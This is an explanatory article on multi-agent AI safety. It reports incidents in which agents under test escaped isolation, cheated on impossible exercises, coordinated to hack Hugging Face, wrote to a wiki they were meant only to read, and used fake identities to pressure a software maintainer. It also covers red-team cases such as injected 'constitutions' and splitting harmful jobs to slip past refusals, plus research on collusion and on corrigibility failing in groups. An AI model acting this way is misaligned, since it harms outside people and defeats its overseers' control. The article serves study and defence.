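# Safety measures for interactions among multiple AI agents

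## What counts as an interaction between AI agents, and what can go wrong in it?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by planning a step, acting through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observing the result and repeating. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of software that runs chatbots. Multi-agent safety is the study of how agents can cause harm through their effects on one another, and how to prevent or limit that harm. It is separate from single-agent safety because two agents can each do what their owners asked and still together produce a result that neither owner wanted.

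An agent works in a repeating loop, unlike a program that answers once and stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The language model plans. A "harness" runs the loop: it turns the model's text into actions, feeds the outcomes back and may pause for a person's approval. A "scaffold" supplies tools and memory. Two running copies of one design count as two agents because each works from its own record of the task. The number of agents can therefore grow quickly, since software is easy to copy and a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

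An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect each other's actions or the information each one has.

### Channels between agents

That definition covers much more than conversation. Direct messages are the most obvious channel. Some coding products, for example, start several worker agents and send each one part of the job. Agents also interact through shared files. Two colleagues' assistants may never exchange a message but still edit the same calendar or codebase, so that one agent plans around what the other has left there.

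Agents that have no other contact can interact through markets and queues, because an agent that changes a price or takes a place in a queue changes everyone else's options. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon, far simpler than today's agents, kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Hammond and colleagues describe the episode as amusing and harmless.

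People also carry information between agents. For example, a buyer pastes her agent's sales forecast into an email, and the supplier's agent uses the forecast to plan production. The two agents now form a system, though neither company set one up.

All these channels need a shared medium, such as a network, a message format or a file system. Operators can build agent infrastructure on top of this medium. This infrastructure consists of shared technical systems outside the agents, such as identity registries, permissions, logs, payment systems and reputation scores.

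### Three settings

The options for managing a channel depend on whose agents it connects. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum common rules that bind any two interacting agents.

In the first setting, one organisation owns every agent. An insurer that runs a chain of agents to process claims, for example, sets their goals and permissions and can switch all of them off. In the second, several owners put agents into a shared environment under rules that they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. Sellers whose pricing agents compete in an online marketplace each govern their own agent, but the marketplace's terms bind them all. In the third, there is no common authority. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent released in January 2026, can check its user in for a flight or deal with a company's customer-service system on the open web, and nobody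 keeps a register of the parties it may meet there. Reid and colleagues advise owners in this setting to treat every counterparty as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

A company can move from one setting to another without noticing. For example, if it builds a help desk for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't control.

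In mid-2026, most multi-agent systems had a single owner. Reid and colleagues consulted people from marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that even within a company, agents were numerous but rarely connected by design. They name two exceptions: coding tools, which start sub-agents under one orchestrating agent, and the assistants of different employees, which encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and code. Customer-facing systems often pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist agent, but usually only one of them is active at a time.

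Some companies had deployed agents to deal with other companies, but many of these deployments had an agent on only one side. Pactum, for example, provides agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, who still respond through people. Industry use in the open setting was small, though more companies were laying the groundwork for it. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. Agents were also writing more of the tools that other agents use. Among servers that offer such tools, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to work by the UK's AI Security Institute cited by Reid and colleagues.

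This account is limited in scope; the acknowledgements thank ten people for the consultations. In its call for research proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, similarly describes most present-day cases as teams of agents under one principal, with systems of many principals beginning to emerge. Both accounts mainly concern what companies intend, but agents can also coordinate when nobody planned for it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, discusses one such incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents secretly worked together to hack another company, Hugging Face.

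### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three kinds, according to whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives match. All three can occur at a warehouse with a few loading docks, where lorries may unload only in slots booked by purchasing agents. The early slots are the most valuable because goods unloaded then reach the shops the same day.

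Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act well together. Suppose a grocery chain runs two purchasing agents that both aim to keep its shelves full at the lowest cost. Both detect that milk is running low, each books a delivery slot and orders a lorryload, and half the milk goes off. Hammond and colleagues apply the term only when agents rank outcomes identically. Two agents that each try to get the 6 a.m. slot for a different owner don't meet this condition because, although their goals are similar, they disagree about who should get the slot.

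Agents that are each competent can still fail together if they follow different conventions. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works when everyone follows it. But when given descriptions of road scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models are old and the set-up makes a clash almost inevitable, so the result is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

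Agents that share a goal and can communicate can, in principle, avoid miscoordination simply by having one announce what it will do and the rest adapt, since none of them gains by lying or departing from the plan. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve, except where agents have no time to communicate or communicating takes too many resources. The problem persisted eighteen months later, when Reid and colleagues listed communication failures between agents among the most common failures in deployed systems.

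Conflict arises when the agents' goals differ. Suppose now that the two purchasing agents belong to rival grocers, and that the warehouse lets anyone book a slot and cancel it for free. A spare booking is worth £20 to the grocer that holds it, as insurance against a late lorry, but it costs the rival £50 by pushing the rival's delivery into the afternoon. Whatever the rival does, a grocer is £20 better off with a spare booking, so both agents make one. Each grocer then gains £20 and loses £50, which leaves it £30 worse off than if neither had made a spare booking. Economists call this a social dilemma.

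Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than everyday speech does, to mean any outcome between parties with partly different interests where another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. This includes lawsuits, wars and the overfishing of a lake. In their example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Few people would make forty phone calls to do this, but an agent removes that obstacle. The assistant has not malfunctioned, and more capable agents would not necessarily solve the problem, because it comes from what each principal stands to gain.

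Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Suppose the warehouse responds to cancelled bookings by auctioning the early slots. At first the two agents bid against each other and the price climbs. After some weeks, one bids only on Mondays and the other only on Tuesdays, so every slot sells at the minimum price and the warehouse loses revenue. This can happen without the agents exchanging messages or either grocer asking for it, because a system that adjusts its bids to past profits can arrive at this pattern by trial and error.

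Agents with the same owner can also collude. If the warehouse assigns one agent to check another's bookings for fraud and the checker approves everything, the two are cooperating when their owner wanted them to oppose each other. Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on the purpose of the arrangement. Taking turns would have resolved the grocers' conflict when bookings were free, but it defeats the purpose of the auction.

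Some failures do not come from agents pursuing their goals competently at all, but from incompetence or from weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Hammond and colleagues therefore add seven risk factors, conditions that make failure more likely whatever the agents' goals:

- Information asymmetries: some agents hold information that others lack, which can lead to misunderstanding, deception or failed bargains.
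- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training methods and users' choices can favour agents with undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can fall into dangerous or unpredictable feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss agreements that would benefit everyone.
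- Emergent agency: a group of harmless systems can have goals or capabilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: systems of many agents bring new kinds of attack and new weak points.

The list is not exhaustive, and its entries overlap. The same entry can also contribute to more than one of the three failures. For example, an agent that does not disclose how urgently it needs a slot may cause confusion if the other agent works for the same grocer, or a stand-off if it works for a rival.

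### Where a measure can act

The warehouse example also shows where someone could intervene. A grocer can change its own agent, for example by capping the number of slots it may hold. It can also change the channel between its two agents by replacing free-text messages with a form that blocks the booking until someone fills in the delivery time. Reid and colleagues rate such structured handoffs among the most effective technical investments an owner can make, though a form cannot help much when two companies interpret "deadline" differently.

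The warehouse owns the shared infrastructure, so it could charge a deposit for each slot, which would remove the £20 advantage of a spare booking. It could also tie every booking to a verified company so that a hoarder cannot come back under another name. Each grocer has records of only its own cancellations, so only the warehouse can see what all the agents are doing and tell that half of all bookings are cancelled overnight. It could install a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically freezes new bookings when cancellations pass a set limit.

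People and institutions also provide safeguards. For example, a manager approves large orders, a contract sets out who pays for an empty dock, and the competition authority looks into odd bidding. Which of these measures a given party can take depends on the setting.

Work on such measures falls into three broad approaches. Monitoring means observing agents' actions and exchanges while they run, to detect and stop harm. Governance consists of the laws, standards, contracts and institutions that set out who must do what and who is responsible for failures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026, for instance, covers standard IDs for agents, incident reporting, liability and insurance. Cooperative AI is research on agents, and on mechanisms such as the warehouse's deposit, that help AI systems and people reach better joint outcomes. The approaches overlap. For example,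 the same memo also proposes continuous monitoring.

### Origin of the field

Researchers simulated groups of interacting agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and built systems for auctions, negotiation and disaster response in the 1990s and early 2000s. The programme called cooperative AI dates from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which argued that AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual systems, and that work on cooperation needed to cover agents whose interests partly conflict as well as agents with a single common goal.

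Dafoe and colleagues named four things that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can rely on, and having institutions that support cooperation. One of their examples is a car in heavy traffic trying to cross several lanes. Another driver will make room only if the car can commit to moving on and not staying in that driver's lane. They also warned that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude outsiders, and that some of the same abilities are useful for coercion.

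Language-model agents have since made the subject more immediate. On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA announced a fund of up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. It offers grants in two tiers, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million, for work on realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, stronger agent infrastructure, and oversight and control. Decisions are due in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some of the problems but leave others unsolved. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, and that the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the behaviour of large groups of agents do not yet exist.

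## What has happened when AI agents met in live systems?

The best-documented encounters between AI agents outside simulations come from tests. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real companies and people. In a study published in February 2026, university researchers gave agents working email accounts and invited colleagues to try to break the agents.

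### The Hugging Face incident

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to retrieve a secret from a piece of software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, and meant them to work alone. By 13 July, about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research.

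The agents all downloaded software packages from a shared repository, where they could see one another's activity. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat and came across the others mostly had impossible exercises. Late on 8 July, one of them discovered that it could create folders in the repository and used a folder's name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in this way. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

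Requests for help were common on the first evening, but agents soon began to divide the work. The agent that had opened the message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer.

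Some agents sought out others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could give the rest useful information but risked ruining the volunteers' own exercises. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it to "please honor commit", and the volunteer seems to have gone ahead.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could declare itself the owner of a task, tell the others to wait, or veto a plan. In one case, when the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then replaced the file. In another, an agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none of them responded.

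Most of this effort was based on the mistaken belief that the automatic scorer would read the full record of the agents' work. The agents were trying to get passing scores on impossible exercises and told one another that this check existed, but OpenAI had not set one up. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026), a Microsoft security researcher who previously studied how people communicate in disasters, argues that three properties of such a group do not always go together: how well it coordinates, whether its shared beliefs are accurate, and whether its actions stay within what anyone authorised.

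The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, another confirmed it on the board, and others used it to get further in. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 then active.

It is harder to say how many joined because others had. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its task but continued, citing "peers doing it". However, an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group. (An agent could have several reasons.) About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, so many might have reacted to the same news in the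 same way without being influenced by the others. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, which may have made them more willing to go along. The 90% figure therefore applies to a self-selected group and doesn't show how readily agents in general follow their peers.

Agents could also restrain one another. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access), and the first agent dropped the plan. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to join the attack and another that would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Such restraint was rare. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but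 none did. Some wrote that they had no way to report what they had seen, but they did not look for one.

### Where OpenAI could have stopped it

The agents' important interactions took place through the package repository, so that was the earliest place to intervene. Wijk and colleagues explain in a note that an agent needed only the minimal permission to install packages to post a message. Separate repositories, or a limit on how many folders one agent could create, would have closed or narrowed this channel. The agents also found other channels, including Hugging Face datasets and an outside file-sharing service, but these carried only a small part of the traffic.

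OpenAI had an earlier warning. Agents in previous runs were leaving each other messages in the repository by 26 June, and on 4 July their heavy use of the repository caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the repository. This erased the messages, although according to Anderson, OpenAI had not detected the message board. A new board appeared the day after the experiments restarted.

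There was still time to intervene after that, because more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first successful extraction of data from Hugging Face's servers. For about the last 19 hours, every agent could see working Hugging Face credentials on the board. Someone reading the board could have stopped the runs, although the messages were in a dense shorthand that even the investigators struggled to follow. Stopping the runs would probably have worked. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, ended at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

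Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off some of its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weaker refusals on hacking requests. The incident therefore does not show whether the disabled monitors would have worked against a group of agents. An ordinary monitor might have flagged the hacking but missed the coordination, or flagged so many legitimate hacking exercises that nobody noticed the real attack. One can infer only that isolation failed as a barrier and that the agents did not make up for the missing monitoring by reporting one another.

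### Limits of the investigation

The figures for the incident are better supported than the account of the agents' motives. To check whether their transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the exact action that produced each one. They found it for 93 of them. They estimate that their data cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board in the period they studied.

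But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and there was so much text that they had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. They caught these agents making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. They could not question the internal model that powered the other 95%.

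OpenAI also agreed the questions and dates with the investigators and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment, and they report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their text notes it. They concede that they made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. Their remit did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or whether training agents to work with other agents had contributed to the behaviour.

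A similar episode makes it less likely that the message board was a one-off. Simon, who works from other people's reconstructions, compares it with a case that began in May 2026. OpenAI agents doing web research were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to a dormant German programming wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. People had edited the site only about twenty times in the previous decade. One agent may have used several names, so the number of agents is unknown. The wiki's operator could have caught this with a circuit breaker that blocked new edits after, say, a hundred in a day.

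### The AI Security Institute's runs

Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute also reached real people. The institute reported in August 2026 that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, which it had carried out with several models. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was running with the filters against misuse disabled. The totals alone don't show that Mythos 5 was more prone to this, since that depends on how many runs each model had.

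In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes but a maintainer decides what to accept. The agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, though Out-Law News, a legal news service, reports that the institute is treating the matter as a serious security incident. The technical paper, which the software developer Willison quotes on his weblog, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

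According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created on the code-hosting site GitHub. He considers this less egregious than the coordination at OpenAI. But this contact means that the 122 runs were not fully independent trials, and that wiping an agent's environment at the end of a run did not remove what it had left on the public internet.

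The two important interactions were between agents, through public repositories, and between an agent and the maintainer. The institute could have guarded against both by blocking the test environment from the open internet, or by requiring a person to approve each new account and each message to an outsider. GitHub could have noticed accounts that passed from one run to another. The maintainer could only judge the code and the people who seemed to be behind it. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had run from 25 to 28 July, so faster detection would probably have helped more than faster containment.

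### *Agents of Chaos*

In both July incidents, agents got out of environments that their operators had tried to close off. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents open communication channels from the start. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, each on its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts and persistent memory, could run commands and edit their own instructions, and talked to people and each other on two Discord servers. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

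Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Eleven of the resulting case studies show failures or weaknesses, and five describe attacks that didn't work as planned. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do.

Most of the failures needed only one agent and a person. For example, Jarvis refused to reveal its owner's social security number but then forwarded an entire email that contained it. Better permissions for a single agent would address this case. But two failures depended on another agent.

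In the first case, Ash and Flux entered a loop after a researcher who owned neither agent told them to respond to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. The cost was small, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped a more expensive exchange. The agents also started a new project that neither owner had requested, a protocol for coordinating with each other. A limit on the number of replies, or a rule that only an owner can start an open-ended task, would have ended the exchange on the first day.

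In the other case, bad instructions passed from agent to agent. A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in special ways. On one of these, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the link with Jarvis unprompted, which gave the researcher a possible route to a second agent. The case study documents these attempts, but no successful shutdown. Ash's owner could have blocked the attack by requiring approval before an outsider's document became part of Ash's standing instructions, and again for every later change to the text.

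In a third case, two agents, Doug and Mira, reached the right answer by a bad method. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking that same Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the email were true. They then treated each other's agreement as further proof, though it added little because both had relied on the same account. They could have checked properly if the owner had arranged a separate way to confirm identity in advance, such as a code word.

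### When the agents behaved safely

Contact between agents also prevented harm. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher was making the same pattern of requests to both of them. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests and asked the owner for guidance. Nobody had told the agents to share this information. The exchange of summaries was the useful part, and an owner could make it routine.

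In another test, a researcher tried to use an agent to spread malicious instructions to other agents through a fake system announcement. The agent decoded the hidden text, recognised an attempt to extract data and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image and when the researcher tried more than 14 versions of a trick using fake administrator tags. Other agents declined to forge the sender of an email or to alter stored emails directly.

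These refusals are weaker evidence than the failures, because one success proves that an attack can work, while a failed attack may only need a better attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one found that it worked in a new private channel, where the agent could not see its earlier suspicions. Doug and Mira, the pair that warned each other, also ran on a different model (Claude) from Ash and Flux, the pair that looped (Kimi), so the study can't show whether the difference in behavior came from the models, the tasks or the way the agents interacted.

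### How much of the activity came from people?

Agents that seem to act on their own may be following a person's instructions. Shapira and colleagues report that people initiated most agent actions in their study and provided most of the high-level direction. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work and run scheduled tasks, but both features often failed during the experiment. Even after an upgrade fixed part of the problem, the researchers did not see agents use these features to pursue a goal unless someone explicitly told them to.

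A misreading of this kind inspired the loop experiment. Agents on the server appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going.

The same doubt applies to Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. That figure counts accounts, and an account may belong to an agent that posts only what its owner requests. Ash posted there about a dispute over a secret, but only after its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. In response, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for what it called credential theft. That reaction is harder to attribute to Ash's owner, though the other agent's owner may have prompted it. Shapira and colleagues did not measure how much of Moltbook's activity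 people directed, and it can't be estimated from their finding about six laboratory agents with faulty scheduling.

Agents can also operate with very little human involvement. In the Hugging Face incident, people wrote the exercises and started the runs, but the agents then worked for days on tasks they assigned one another.

The important interaction on Moltbook was one agent's public accusation against another, and a safety measure could have taken effect when each agent posted. Owners could require approval before their agents publicly name a person or another agent. The site could also ask each agent's software to record whether a post began with a person's instruction, a scheduled task or a message from another agent. Owners could falsify this record, but without it, neither the site nor outside researchers can easily tell whether posts come from the agents themselves or from people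 directing them.

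## Why is it not enough to make each agent safe?

Developers mostly train and test agents one at a time. The case for also testing and controlling groups of agents rests on a short argument:

1. Tests of a single agent show how that agent behaves alone.
2. The harm that people suffer depends on what all the agents around them do together.
3. A group can lack a property that every one of its members has.
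4. Therefore, showing that each agent is safe does not show that the group is safe.

A group of safe agents can be unsafe, but this doesn't imply that such groups usually are. Some properties do carry over from members to groups. If no agent in a company ever sends an email, the group never sends one either. A spending limit doesn't carry over, because a hundred agents that may each spend £100 can spend £10,000 between them. The practical question is whether the properties that developers try to give every agent, such as refusing harmful work, accepting correction and behaving ethically, carry over to groups.

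### Refusing harmful work

An agent can refuse only what it recognises as harmful, so people can get around its refusals by splitting a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. The hacking group GTG-1002 did this with Anthropic's Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anderson notes that Anthropic's monitoring failed for the same reason. Developers can block whole subjects, as Anthropic tries to do in the highest-risk areas with its Claude Fable model, but people can still split up harmful jobs in other subjects, and the blocks turn away people with legitimate questions.

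### Accepting correction

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets a person stop it or change it. Even an agent that cares only about results can have a reason to be corrigible, because its owner may know something it doesn't. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed this idea in 2017 as the "off-switch game". An agent has a plan that is worth *u* to its owner, but only the owner knows *u*. The agent can carry out the plan at once, scrap it (which is worth 0), or wait for the owner to approve the plan or switch the agent off. Waiting gives the owner a chance to block a bad plan, but owners make mistakes and sometimes block a good one.

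In the model, the owner approves a plan with probability e^(*u*/β) / (1 + e^(*u*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone owner. Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is then its best choice exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and +σ²/2β. The agent therefore waits when it is unsure, and otherwise goes ahead or gives up.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to two agents and shows that agents that would each wait when alone may both refuse to wait when together. In its example, two agents each control a possible advertising campaign for a firm, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's profit, *u*₁ or *u*₂. If both run, they share a budget and the firm earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Both agents want the firm to profit,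 but they disagree about which campaign will be profitable. Each expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. The variance and β are both 1, so an agent on its own waits as long as it expects between −0.5 and 0.5.

The table gives the profit that agent 1 expects, followed by the profit that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
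| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects slightly more profit from waiting (0.49) than from launching (0.48), and vice versa. Each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 would lower its expected profit from −0.10 to −0.18 if it went back to waiting. Both launching is the only outcome in which neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone, although each expected more profit when both were waiting. Each agent risks the manager approving only the other campaign, and it can remove that risk by launching its own.

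Whether an agent launches or waits depends on how much its plan adds when the other agent's plan goes ahead anyway. For agent 1, this is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂, or 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂). Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. It launches because 0.384 is above the limit for waiting, which is half the variance, or 0.16. If the campaigns had separate budgets and their profits simply added up, campaign 1 would add *u*₁ whatever agent 2 did, and both agents would wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over to groups of any size in this additive case. But even a small bonus for running both campaigns can make an agent stop waiting. With a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55 and launches.

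This proves that the failure can happen, but it was not tested on language models. The failure also requires a manager who makes many mistakes. With β at 1, the manager has a 27% chance of approving a campaign that would lose 1. If the manager always chose correctly, waiting would never leave the agents worse off. The agents also decide at the same moment and cannot talk, so they cannot compare their forecasts.

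### Behaving ethically

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ethical behaviour carries over from single agents to teams. Single agents and teams built from the same model received 12 tasks in which a more profitable answer could be a less ethical one.

In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy of AI agents wrote a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits. These tasks were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised real companies. The agents played managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. For comparison, a single agent received the list of roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its proposal. A language model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it fitted Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets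 out how its models should behave. In the other two tasks, a team of coding agents, or one coding agent with extra time, had to write software.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this lead came from refusals, which count as perfectly ethical and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the lead was still 2.27 points. Shen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by the consequences of carrying them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38. Because the raters were crowdworkers, these scores reflect ordinary moral judgement rather than expertise in ethics or law.

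In one software task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A quarter of the patients in the data had sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Teams wrote most of the cheapest programs, which also missed the most cases of sepsis. Teams tried a wider range of methods, while single agents most often just asked a language model for a decision. The gap between teams and single agents may therefore partly reflect the teams' more thorough search, which is more likely to find extreme solutions when saving money conflicts with saving patients.

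The transcripts suggest two further causes. When a manager agent divided up a task, ethical concerns tended to disappear unless it wrote them into the instructions. Agents with broad roles raised objections, but those that only searched the web or projected revenue did not. Objections also had little effect. Agents working on the proposal ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In a task about recommending news articles, one agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to review it. The second agent approved it without comment, even though it had designed a more balanced method itself.

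Shen and colleagues varied the team's hierarchy, roles and connections in 90 consultancies and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of them.

### Failing together

Agents can also fail as a group because they are too similar. Suppose 100 agents each make a certain mistake 1% of the time. On average, one of them makes it, whether the agents are independent or identical. If they are independent, none of them makes it 37% of the time, and five or more make it 0.3% of the time. Identical agents in the same situation all make it together 1% of the time, and otherwise none do.

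When agents make the same mistakes at the same time, the average cost doesn't change if each mistake costs, say, a £50 refund, but it does if damage rises sharply once many agents fail at once. Suppose each agent makes a mistake 1% of the time. A payment system that can handle ten faulty orders at a time will almost never fail with independent agents but will fail one time in a hundred with identical ones. Similarity also weakens checks. If an independent reviewer misses 1% of an agent's mistakes, one job in 10,000 goes wrong. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent and misses the same mistakes, one job in 100 goes wrong.

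Real agents fall between these extremes, because even copies of one model have different instructions and records, and their answers vary at random. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

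Similar choices do more harm when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Similarity may not be the only reason. Each agent had more to gain from asking often once the others were doing so, and a mixture of different models could have behaved the same way.

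Something in a shared environment can also trigger the same misbehaviour in many agents at once. Anderson gives the example of an AI company's codebase, where large numbers of agents work on the same files. He argues that this undermines the reassurance people commonly take from evidence that a model does not pursue a hidden goal across situations. Agents without such a goal could still all misbehave when they meet the same trigger.

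### How bad ideas spread

Agents can also influence one another, so a problem in one can spread to many. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them an ideology to spread by private message. They had developed the ideology's wording by trial and error, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted another agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly argued for the ideology by the end.

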